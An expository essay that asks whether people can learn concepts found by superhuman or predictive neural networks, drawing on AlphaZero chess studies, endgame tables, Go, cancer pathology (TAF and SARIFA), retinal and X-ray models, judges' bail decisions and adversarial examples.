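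Some of what a network learns is peculiar to one training run. In the Ruy Lopez, a very old chess opening, Black has two replies on the third move that many experts consider equally good. Of four AlphaZero networks trained separately, two gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the remaining two favored the other reply almost as strongly. Someone who studied only one of these networks might mistake a quirk of its training for knowledge that people lack.

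### A search without labels

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that nobody had listed. To decide which layers to search, they ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied, a number called the rank. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. In layer 23, which helps to choose the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The ranks of the raw boards were nearly equal (728 and 730), so AlphaZero's positions were not more varied to begin with. The researchers took the higher ranks in layers 19 and 23 as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games, and searched those two layers.

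They then took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves. The stronger version's choice in these positions probably depends on something it learned late in training.

In each position, the researchers looked for a sparse direction that, at every step, scores the line AlphaZero's search selected above the lines it rejected, including those that branched off only after a move or two. They reversed the comparison for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

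This produced many candidate directions, some of which represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero's network could learn them. For each candidate, they collected prototypes, meaning positions where the direction separates the selected line from a rejected one. The student was the latest version of the network that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the finished network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

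After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This comparison matters because any student might improve by imitating a stronger player, whichever positions it trained on.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the rule for choosing a student. In many cases the earlier networks may already have learned the idea, so the removed candidates were not necessarily impossible to teach.

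The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main directions found in human games, and then from those found in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

In a network with three activations, human games might vary only the first two, while AlphaZero's games vary all three. A concept with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) needs the third activation. The closest match that can be built from human games is (0.6, 0, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's games can reproduce the direction exactly, so the concept's novelty is 0.64. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty was positive however many main directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 original candidates, 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

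Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, so the novelty score measures how well human games cover a concept as AlphaZero represents it, not what grandmasters know. A player may understand an idea but rarely get to use it, because opponents avoid the positions where it works. The concept would then look novel even though people already understand it.

### Four world champions and 103 puzzles

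Schut and colleagues taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same concepts. The players first tried four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers never described the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

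| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

If every puzzle were an independent test, the 95% confidence interval for the gain of 22 percentage points would run from about 4 to 40 points. The uncertainty is greater than that, because the puzzles come in groups of four and all the answers come from four people. One player also accounts for nearly half of the gain. The other three players' combined score rose from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in seven.

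Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If the lessons had no effect and each score that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But the 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11. With eight rises and two falls, their standard error cannot be much below 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero.

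The study also had no control group. The student networks were compared using random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied such positions. The players may have learned only AlphaZero's general style, or may have started to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility and reply that players at this level look for hidden ideas anyway, which makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out. They call the study a proof of concept, and it is reasonable to conclude that top players can probably learn something specific from such puzzles.

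The five concepts without a rise are weak evidence that some concepts are beyond human reach. Suppose all 13 were equally learnable, and the chance of solving a puzzle rose from 25% to 47% for each. With only four puzzles before and four after, about five of the 13 concepts (38%) would still show no rise.

### Which kind of gap did the grandmasters cross?

Two of the puzzles belong to the same concept. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where a black pawn could advance to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance has weakened the shelter of Black's king. A few moves later White can give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White is better after this exchange, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

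In the other puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. A grandmaster who had studied the solution explained that the queen move stops a black knight, protects a pawn and puts the queen on a better square for the sacrifice, which he called "not natural".

Each move makes sense in familiar chess terms once someone has seen it, but it's much less clear what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues admit this and say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That describes a great deal of good chess, so a player could hardly use it to recognize the positions where the concept applies.

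The grandmasters may have learned a real pattern shared by the examples but been unable to state it, which would make the concept tacit. Or a better description may exist, in which case the concept is only unnamed. Their scores fit both possibilities, because they learned from examples and never had to teach anyone the concept in words.

The scores are also consistent with players learning a new way to use concepts they already knew. Schut and colleagues write that the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. They suggest that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on the value of pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A player who learned to worry less about losing material might solve more puzzles without learning a new concept. The researchers linked one of these concepts to controlling space and recapturing pieces,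 but they did not test whether a weighted sum of familiar concepts could replace it.

In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their evidence supports this at most for the few concepts that passed the filters.

### Perfect play without an explanation

The strongest candidates for structure that people cannot learn come from chess endgames. When few pieces remain, a computer can work out perfect play. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the usual method, working backwards from the end of the game. The computer marks every position where one side is checkmated, then every position from which a player can force one of those, and so on until it finds no new positions. This produces a table that gives the best move in every position.

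The best moves in such tables can look artificial even to strong players, and *Learning to Play* describes some of them as counter-intuitive. According to *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018), the tables for up to seven pieces take up about 140 terabytes and include a position where the quickest forced checkmate takes 545 moves. Nobody can memorise these tables or work out such a win at the board.

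However, an endgame table is not a concept, and neither is a table of coin tosses. A concept would be a regularity that made most of the table's entries unnecessary.

Some endgames have such regularities. With a king and rook against a lone king, there are 175,168 positions with White to move, yet beginners learn to win all of them. The strategy in *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* uses a notion called "room", which is half the perimeter of the rectangle in which the rook confines the black king. A rectangle of three squares by four has a room of 7, and White tries to make the room smaller. A rule like this only has to produce a win, whereas the table gives the fastest one. Most of the table's detail may be needed only to make the win as fast as possible.

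### Roycroft and the two bishops

Donald Michie wanted to know whether people could learn an endgame that looked much less regular, and he chose king and two bishops against king and knight. Chess books had said that the side with the knight could draw using a defence devised by Kling and Horwitz. In 1983 a table computed by Ken Thompson of Bell Labs showed that the bishops win even against that defence.

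John Roycroft, a leading expert on endgames, used the table to study the ending, and the researchers then tested him. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that he could not master the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". He also divided one of the longest wins into five phases, and his magazine *EG* published detailed descriptions of how to win.

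Other players could use analysis drawn from the table. At the Linares tournament in 1992, the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to this ending. *A Database as a Second* describes how Timman prepared from published computer analysis and won. Because he knew which position he would resume from, he could concentrate on a small part of the ending.

Roycroft's results therefore show that some of the structure was accessible to a human, but they give little evidence about whether the part he did not master was also accessible. He was only one learner, and he had no teacher because nobody had understood the ending before him. He might have learned more with a better set of intermediate ideas.

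Michie and Hayes-Michie then studied two bishops against a queen, which they expected to be even harder. They sent 13 grandmasters a perfectly played 71-move win and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the others were awed by the complexity, but they may just have been too busy to do hours of unpaid analysis.

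The researchers called such problems "ultra-complex domains", meaning that experts have no effective concepts for them and cannot construct any unaided. They hoped that machines would invent the missing concepts and teach them. Stephen Muggleton's program CIGOL took a first step with a much easier problem, learning which positions with two kings and a rook are illegal. From two examples in which the kings stood too close together, it formed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. It temporarily labelled the relation p39 and prompted the user for a name. The user typed "adjacent". The user could name the relation because they already had the concept, whereas in an ultra-complex domain they would have to learn what p39 meant before a name could help.

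Nunn (1993), a grandmaster and mathematician, described how people can use the tables to correct old theory, check endings from real games and explore an ending interactively. A computer can list every mutual zugzwang in an ending, which is a position where whichever side has to move would do better to pass. A player can learn the important ones as landmarks and aim for them. Nunn had already used this method to study the ending of rook and pawn against rook in his book *Secrets of Rook Endings* (1992).

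A player who follows such advice still won't always find the quickest win. The landmarks and rules of thumb are an accessible part of the table, but the rest is inaccessible in practice without the table. Nobody knows how much of the rest has a compact structure that people haven't found yet, and how much consists of exceptions that any mind would have to memorise.

### What Go players changed

Go offers a larger record of what people have learned from superhuman programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They used a strong Go program to compare the winning chances after each human move with those after the program's own choice. Professionals made clearly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously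 unseen moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

The improvement means that people could learn at least some of the knowledge in the programs, but it does not show what form that knowledge took in the players. A professional may have memorised a program's favourite sequences, revised an old rule of thumb, or developed a feel for positions that is hard to explain, and any of these would improve the moves.

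Some of the best-known changes are revised rules of thumb. Go professionals now often invade a corner early at the 3-3 point, the intersection three lines in from both edges. Teachers used to discourage this because it gives the opponent a wall of stones facing the centre. Players can describe the new approach in familiar terms by saying that the invasion is good earlier than they thought and the wall is worth less. In chess, people who studied AlphaZero's games noticed that it often advanced the pawns at the edges of the board, which is just as easy to describe.

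Such examples are a biased sample, since people can only write about lessons they can put into words. Tacit learning would show up in players' moves without appearing in the books. Researchers could test for it by having professionals teach in words alone and measuring how much of their own improvement they pass on.

### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

If superhuman skill depends on concepts that people lack, human concepts might become harder to read in the layers closest to a network's decision. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for this in an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They used 1,500 expert-chosen positions to test six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a pawn protects a knight. Their best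 probes identified the concepts with roughly 80% to 85% accuracy in layers 2 and 5. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% (chance) and 65%.

Lomasov and colleagues also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Probes fitted on ordinary chess did worse on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts, and the researchers take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. They describe the drop as 10% to 20%, but across their three methods and six concepts it ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

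Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers develop "alien" representations. A simpler explanation is that those layers discard information that is no longer needed. The network has to evaluate a move, and once earlier layers have taken an outpost into account, later layers may need only its effect on that evaluation.

In other work, human concepts do not all fade in the later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers as training went on, but that threats of immediate checkmate became easier to read all the way through the network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that the pair of bishops is clearest in AlphaZero's middle to late layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tracked a chess network's preferences for Stockfish's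 concepts from layer to layer and found that they were volatile in the early layers but followed consistent trends in the middle and late layers. Preferring a concept differs from containing information about it, so this result doesn't contradict the probe results, but it suggests that human concepts still help to describe what late layers do.

A probe may also fail because a network stores many overlapping features in the same activations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) addresses this by splitting the network's activity into a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can examine these features where a probe for a familiar concept finds nothing. Each feature still needs the same checks for usefulness and novelty as AlphaZero's directions.

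Human concepts faded in the deeper layers of the network that Lomasov and colleagues studied. But the network has a rating of 2750, which the best human players match or exceed, so fading alone does not show that a network has superhuman knowledge.

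## What do medical and other image models show?

Image models are easier to compare with people than game programs are, because their output doesn't also depend on a search through future moves. Researchers can give a network and a doctor the same picture. If the network does better, they can look for what the doctor missed and try to teach it to doctors.

### Tumour cells next to fat

The clearest case of an unnamed concept comes from research on bowel cancer. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on microscope slides of surgically removed tumours. The training data for each patient were the slides and a record of whether and when the patient died of the cancer, with no indication of which features of the tissue mattered.

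They measured its performance by the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died of the cancer within five years than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.70 on one set of 1,239 patients and 0.69 on a later set of 738. That is modest, but the network had picked up something that doctors' records lacked. Nine familiar facts about the patient and the tumour gave an AUC of about 0.68 alone, and adding the network's score raised it to 0.73 in the first set and 0.72 in the second.

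To find out what the network had learned, Wulczyn and colleagues first tried to predict its risk scores from familiar features such as the tumour's grade, its depth and whether it had reached the lymph nodes. These explained only 18% of the variation. They then sorted 100,000 small patches of tumour into 200 groups by appearance, using a second network trained on everyday photographs to judge which images look alike. For each patient, they calculated the share of the tumour that belonged to each group. The 200 shares explained 73% of the variation in risk scores in one set of patients and 80% in the other. Ten of the groups explained about 60%.

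The group of patches most strongly linked to high risk showed small clumps of poorly formed tumour cells beside fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named it the tumor adipose feature, or TAF. Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next group and 1.03 for cancer cells inside small vessels, the known danger sign with the highest score. The amount of TAF in a tumour predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.66, almost as well as the whole network, which had an AUC of 0.68.

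Five people then tried to learn the feature. They studied 50 patches that had it, practised on 50 more with feedback, and judged 200 new ones, half of which had it. The three non-specialists scored 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%, and the two pathologists scored 87.0% and 90.5%. All five were co-authors of the paper, so they were not typical learners, but their scores show that people can learn the feature quickly.

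It is less certain that the five people learned the survival network's own concept. The correct answers came from the grouping by appearance, so they learned to recognise a group of similar-looking patches that the network scores highly. The network might respond to the fat, the clumps of cells or something else those patches share. Editing the fat out of the images and checking whether the scores fall would help separate these possibilities.

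TAF still predicted survival among patients whose tumours had all reached the same depth category, so it adds something to depth, which doctors already record. This comparison matters because the outer layers of the bowel contain fat. Tumour cells beside fat could therefore have just meant that the tumour had grown deep, and TAF would not have been a new concept.

One of the ten groups consisted largely of out-of-focus patches, and blur is a fault of the scan, not a property of the tumour. In the first set of patients, those with a larger share of these patches tended to have lower risk scores. The patches also showed mostly low-grade cancer, which may explain the association, and the association was not reliable in the second set. Still, a feature can influence a network and be easy to describe without being worth naming.

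### The same discovery with a microscope

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, published a description of nearly the same feature in the same year, without using a neural network. When a tumour grows into fat, the body usually lays down a band of fibrous tissue between the two. The Augsburg group noticed that in some tumours this band is missing in places, and that patients with those tumours do worse. They called these places Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas, or SARIFA. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if at least one tumour gland, or a group of at least five tumour cells, touches fat cells at the tumour's growing edge with no fibrous tissue or inflammation in between.

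In *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, Märkl, Reitsam and colleagues (2024) explain that they set the threshold at five cells to distinguish SARIFA from tumour budding, an established danger sign that covers single cells and clusters of up to four. They report that checking a slide takes 21.6 seconds on average.

Different pathologists who apply the definition mostly reach the same verdict. Researchers measure this with a score called kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by luck:

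kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival*, found an average chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.80 among eight investigators. Roughly 30% of bowel cancers are SARIFA-positive. Two people who each said "positive" at random 30% of the time would agree on 58% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), so a kappa of 0.80 corresponds to agreement on about 92%. We would expect this much agreement on an unnamed concept once somebody has described it. It doesn't prove that words are enough, because pathologists also learn from published pictures, and the definition assumes that the reader can already recognise a tumour gland.

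The two features overlap but are not the same. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024), pathologists checked the published TAF patches for SARIFA. Members of both original teams co-wrote the paper. All 25 of the patches most typical of TAF showed SARIFA, as did 117 of the full 175 (67%). None of the 125 patches without TAF did. In the TAF patches without SARIFA, a thin band of tissue separated the tumour from the fat, only mucus touched the fat, or inflammatory cells or nerve clusters in the fat resembled cancer.

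The researchers also examined 138 bowel cancers without SARIFA, of which 45 had TAF. Survival was not reliably worse for those 45 patients than for the other 93, so the danger may come from direct contact, which only the human definition requires. But with so few patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and overall survival did tend to be worse in patients with TAF. Even if the human definition proves better, that would be only weak evidence against the survival network, because the grouping by appearance set the boundary of TAF.

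Later studies support both features. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) found that pathologists could learn to score TAF consistently and that their scores separated patients by risk in new data. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, July 2026) pooled data on 5,932 bowel cancer patients from seven groups. After adjustment for other risk factors, SARIFA-positive patients died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01).

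Every study in that analysis looked back at old cases, and nobody has yet shown that using SARIFA to choose treatments helps patients. Foersch, Harb and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers*, still want pathologists to include SARIFA in their reports. The evidence is thinner for other organs. Mikhaleva, Martynova and colleagues (2026) report in *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* that the evidence for prostate cancer comes from a single group of 301 patients, in whom the differences in survival were not statistically significant.

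The 2026 analysis also proposes a third name, "tumour–adipocyte contact", because it describes the feature better than the acronym does. This phrase of three ordinary words nearly defines the concept ("adipocyte" means "fat cell"). Pathologists could always see tumour cells, fat and contact between them, but they weren't in the habit of treating that contact as a category of its own. Some of them began to do so without help from a machine. TAF therefore fits the description of an unnamed concept better than anything from chess or Go.

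Naming one concept doesn't account for everything a network has learned. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a different survival network in more than 4,000 patients. In the 349 cases with complete data, SARIFA was associated with 8.4 times the odds of a high-risk score. Yet SARIFA, tumour depth and lymph node status together explained only 29.6% of the variation in the scores. High scores were also associated with other familiar features, including tumour budding and poorly formed cells, and some of the variation is surely noise. The remaining variation could reflect something new, but nobody has isolated it.

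### Telling men's eyes from women's

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They had never learned to tell a patient's sex from these photographs, and had no reason to try. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs* (2018), by Poplin and colleagues at Google, showed that a neural network could do it with an AUC of 0.97. This means that, given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network would tell which was which about 97 times in 100.

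Maps of the image regions that most influenced this network highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. These maps show where the information is but not what it is. For example, a doctor still wouldn't know whether to look at the optic disc's size, colour or edge.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used the maps to form guesses and then tested them. They trained a network to predict sex from only 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.728 on test photographs from Vancouver and 0.658 on those from a public collection. They also had a program alter photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like vessels and a sharper optic disc. The team used these pictures to list 14 measurable differences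 between men's and women's eyes.

Nine of the 14 differences appeared in 100 photographs that the network had never processed, and five of those nine also appeared in another 400. These five are that men's retinal vessels have a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and cover more of the upper outer retina, and that the area around the optic disc is darker in men. The second round was needed because it showed that the differences were much smaller than the first round had suggested. Men's and women's average number of branches differed by 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs, but by only 0.27 in the next 400.

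The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw a man's eye and a woman's eye side by side and tried to pick the man's. Training took about 15 minutes and consisted of an illustrated presentation followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback.

| Group | Before training | During practice, with feedback | After training, without feedback |
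|---|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| 31 non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before the training, neither the ophthalmologists nor the other group did reliably better than chance. Afterwards both did, and the ophthalmologists' years of examining retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick sexing, where novices caught up with professionals after someone told them what to look for.

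Because the participants chose between one man's eye and one woman's, their percentages can be compared directly with an AUC. A score of 66% corresponds to 0.66, which lies between the two results of Delavari's network. Delavari and colleagues take this to suggest that people may have learned everything they could from the network. But equal scores can come from different cues, and checking whether people and the network make mistakes on the same eyes would be a better test.

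The experiment also leaves open whether the concept is unnamed or tacit, since everyone received descriptions, pictures and feedback together. A rough calculation gives a hint. If a cue separates men from women by d standard deviations and its values follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The strongest of the five verified cues, the number of branching points, has a d of 0.30, which gives an AUC of 0.58. If the five cues were independent, using all of them perfectly would give about 0.65. They aren't independent, because an eye with more branches also has more branching points, so the true figure is probably lower. People nevertheless scored 66%, judging by eye. The practice may have taught them something that the descriptions left out, or the test may have contained easier photographs.

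### From 66% to 97%

The trained participants chose wrongly in 34 pairs out of 100, and Poplin's network would do so in three. Part of this gap comes from what the participants were taught rather than from human limits. They learned only what researchers had managed to extract from Delavari's network, and nobody has tried to teach people what Poplin's network learned from almost 1.8 million photographs, about 540 times as many as Delavari's used.

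The remaining signal could be one strong cue that nobody has noticed, or a large number of weak ones. The same formula shows how weak cues add up. With n independent cues of equal strength, d grows by a factor of √n. For cues that each separate the sexes by 0.3 standard deviations, the results are:

| Number of independent cues | AUC when combined |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
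| 80 | 0.97 |

So 80 cues, each about as strong as the best one Delavari and colleagues verified, could account for everything Poplin's network does. People could understand and describe every cue and still be unable to combine them by eye, because the rule for combining them would be too long to use in practice, as some other written rules are.

Some evidence supports this view. Delavari and colleagues describe a study in which Yamashita and colleagues compared about 40 measurements of men's and women's retinas, then combined those that differed to predict sex with 77.9% accuracy. The study did not correct for testing so many measurements on the same photographs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Even so, measurements that people defined may account for a good part of the image models' accuracy.

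A strong unnoticed cue is also possible. Earlier studies pointed to the macula, the central area responsible for sharp vision, but Delavari's 14 hypotheses covered it only with two measurements of blood vessels. If the cue is there, describing it correctly might raise people's scores as suddenly as the instruction sheet did for chick sexers. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a study of residents of the Japanese island of Kumejima, concludes that the features behind the best networks' predictions remain elusive and compares them with the unexplained moves of chess and Go programs.

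Artefacts may contribute too. If men and women in a collection tended to visit different clinics, a network could learn to recognise each clinic's camera. If they tended to have different diseases, it could learn to recognise the diseases, which is why Delavari and colleagues left out diseased eyes. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that networks trained on small sets of diseased eyes did as well as, or better than, earlier networks that also had small training sets. It suggests that the disease may look different in men and women, which would be a real difference but one found only in diseased eyes.

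True inaccessibility is the least supported of these explanations. Fifteen minutes of training raised people's accuracy from chance to 66%, with no sign that it had reached a ceiling.

### Faces and judges' decisions

A similar method has worked outside medicine. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how American judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. They trained a network to predict the decision from the defendant's police photograph alone. The photograph accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Race, other demographic facts and the facial traits psychologists had already studied, such as how trustworthy a face looks, did not fully explain this.

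Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted people to name what the network had found. They used a second network to generate pairs of realistic faces that looked much alike but had different predicted chances of jail. Volunteers guessed which face in each pair was more likely to belong to someone the judge had jailed, then learned whether they were right. After many pairs, they described the difference in their own words, and many mentioned grooming. Other people then rated how well-groomed defendants looked in real police photographs, and the defendants who looked better groomed had gone to jail less often.

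The researchers then repeated the procedure with pairs that differed in other ways. This time the volunteers noticed that some faces were wider or fuller (termed "heavy-faced" in the paper). Defendants with these faces also went to jail less often.

The final step, in which new people apply the description to new photographs, resembles the test for an unnamed concept. The raters needed no training because "well-groomed" is an ordinary word. But this means the case doesn't show a vocabulary gap. People already had the concept and the word, and the network showed that grooming is correlated with judges' decisions, which they hadn't known. "Heavy-faced" is closer to a new label, but anyone who can tell a round face from a thin one has the concept.

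The result also does not prove that judges respond to grooming. A defendant who looks tidy in a police photograph may also have a home, a job and a family member in the courtroom, and a judge may be responding to those. The two features also leave part of the network's predictions unexplained. The volunteers could name only differences large enough to notice in a pair of faces, so the method would miss a prediction based on dozens of tiny differences.

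### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. The AUCs were 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists cannot do this and know of no feature that would make it possible.

The team tested the obvious explanations one at a time. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while breast density and the pattern of diseases each reached 0.61. When the team filtered out either the fine detail or the coarse shapes, the networks could often still predict race, some of them even from images so degraded that a person could no longer tell they were X-rays. The signal is therefore not confined to one body part or one scale of detail.

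These tests make any single familiar explanation unlikely, but they can't rule out a combination. By the same arithmetic as for the retina, about 114 independent cues, each as weak as body mass index, would give an AUC of 0.91. A researcher who checked them one at a time would dismiss them all. A combination is more plausible for race than for sex, because race is a social category that people report about themselves, so no single part of the body has to correspond to it. Differences in diet, work, income and medical care could each slightly affect an image, as could inherited differences in build.

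Some of the traces may come from the equipment. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), William Lotter found that technical factors, such as image contrast and how much of the body the image covers, affect networks' predictions of race. Reducing their influence also narrowed the gap between racial groups in how often a diagnostic network missed disease. Such an artefact is a real regularity in the data, and a network can use it on new patients from the same hospitals. But people would gain no medical knowledge by learning it, and it might stop working at a hospital with different machines.

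There is probably a signal that people don't see, which includes some artefacts, and it certainly hasn't been explained. People may still be able to grasp it. The radiologists' failure shows only how people perform without training on this task, since nobody has published an experiment that trained people on thousands of X-rays with feedback, or that showed them pairs of altered X-rays as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with faces. This case therefore remains undecided by the tests for the three kinds of gap.

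This matters even if the question remains unsettled, because a network trained for another purpose may pick up the same signal without anyone noticing. In their 2026 study of the bowel cancer network, Reitsam and colleagues found that Black patients were more likely than white patients to fall into the high-risk group. The numbers were small, and the difference might reflect real differences in the tumours or in care. A doctor who can't see what the network responds to can't tell these possibilities apart by looking at the slide.

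### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

The best candidate for a machine-only concept in images comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, while people see no change. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the changes add patterns that predict what is in a picture but that people don't notice. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as a malfunction.

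The paper defines its terms for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f assigns a number to each image x.

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all permitted small changes δ

Suppose the classes are dogs (+1) and cats (−1), and a feature based on ear shape has a usefulness of 0.6. If a tiny change to the pixels can lower that usefulness by at most 0.1, the feature's robust usefulness is 0.5. A faint texture might have a usefulness of 0.1, which a tiny change can lower by 0.3. Its robust usefulness is −0.2, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class on average. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature non-robust, and training a network only for accuracy does not discourage its use.

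In the main experiment, the researchers took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes and picked a new class at random for each one. They altered each photograph imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to the new class, then labeled it as that class. To a person, the photographs look mislabeled, with dogs marked "cat" and ships marked "frog". The researchers trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. It could only have learned to do this from the changes that people can't see.

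This amounts to a transfer test like the one Schut and colleagues used for chess concepts. A second network learned to do a real task from the first network's patterns, so the patterns hold usable knowledge. But they may not be a single unit of knowledge, because the changes could carry thousands of separate regularities, and no one has sorted these into reusable distinctions.

Others have qualified the result. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool one network but from which another network learns nothing, so some adversarial examples are malfunctions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, for example by filling in missing parts of images. This suggests that the patterns depend partly on the training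 method as well as on the world. They may also depend partly on how people collected and compressed the photographs, in which case they would be artefacts, like the scanner's blur.

People are somewhat sensitive to these changes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed participants two versions of the same photograph, one altered so that networks would take it for, say, a cat, and the other altered so that networks would take it for something else. Participants had to say which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed no cat. They chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

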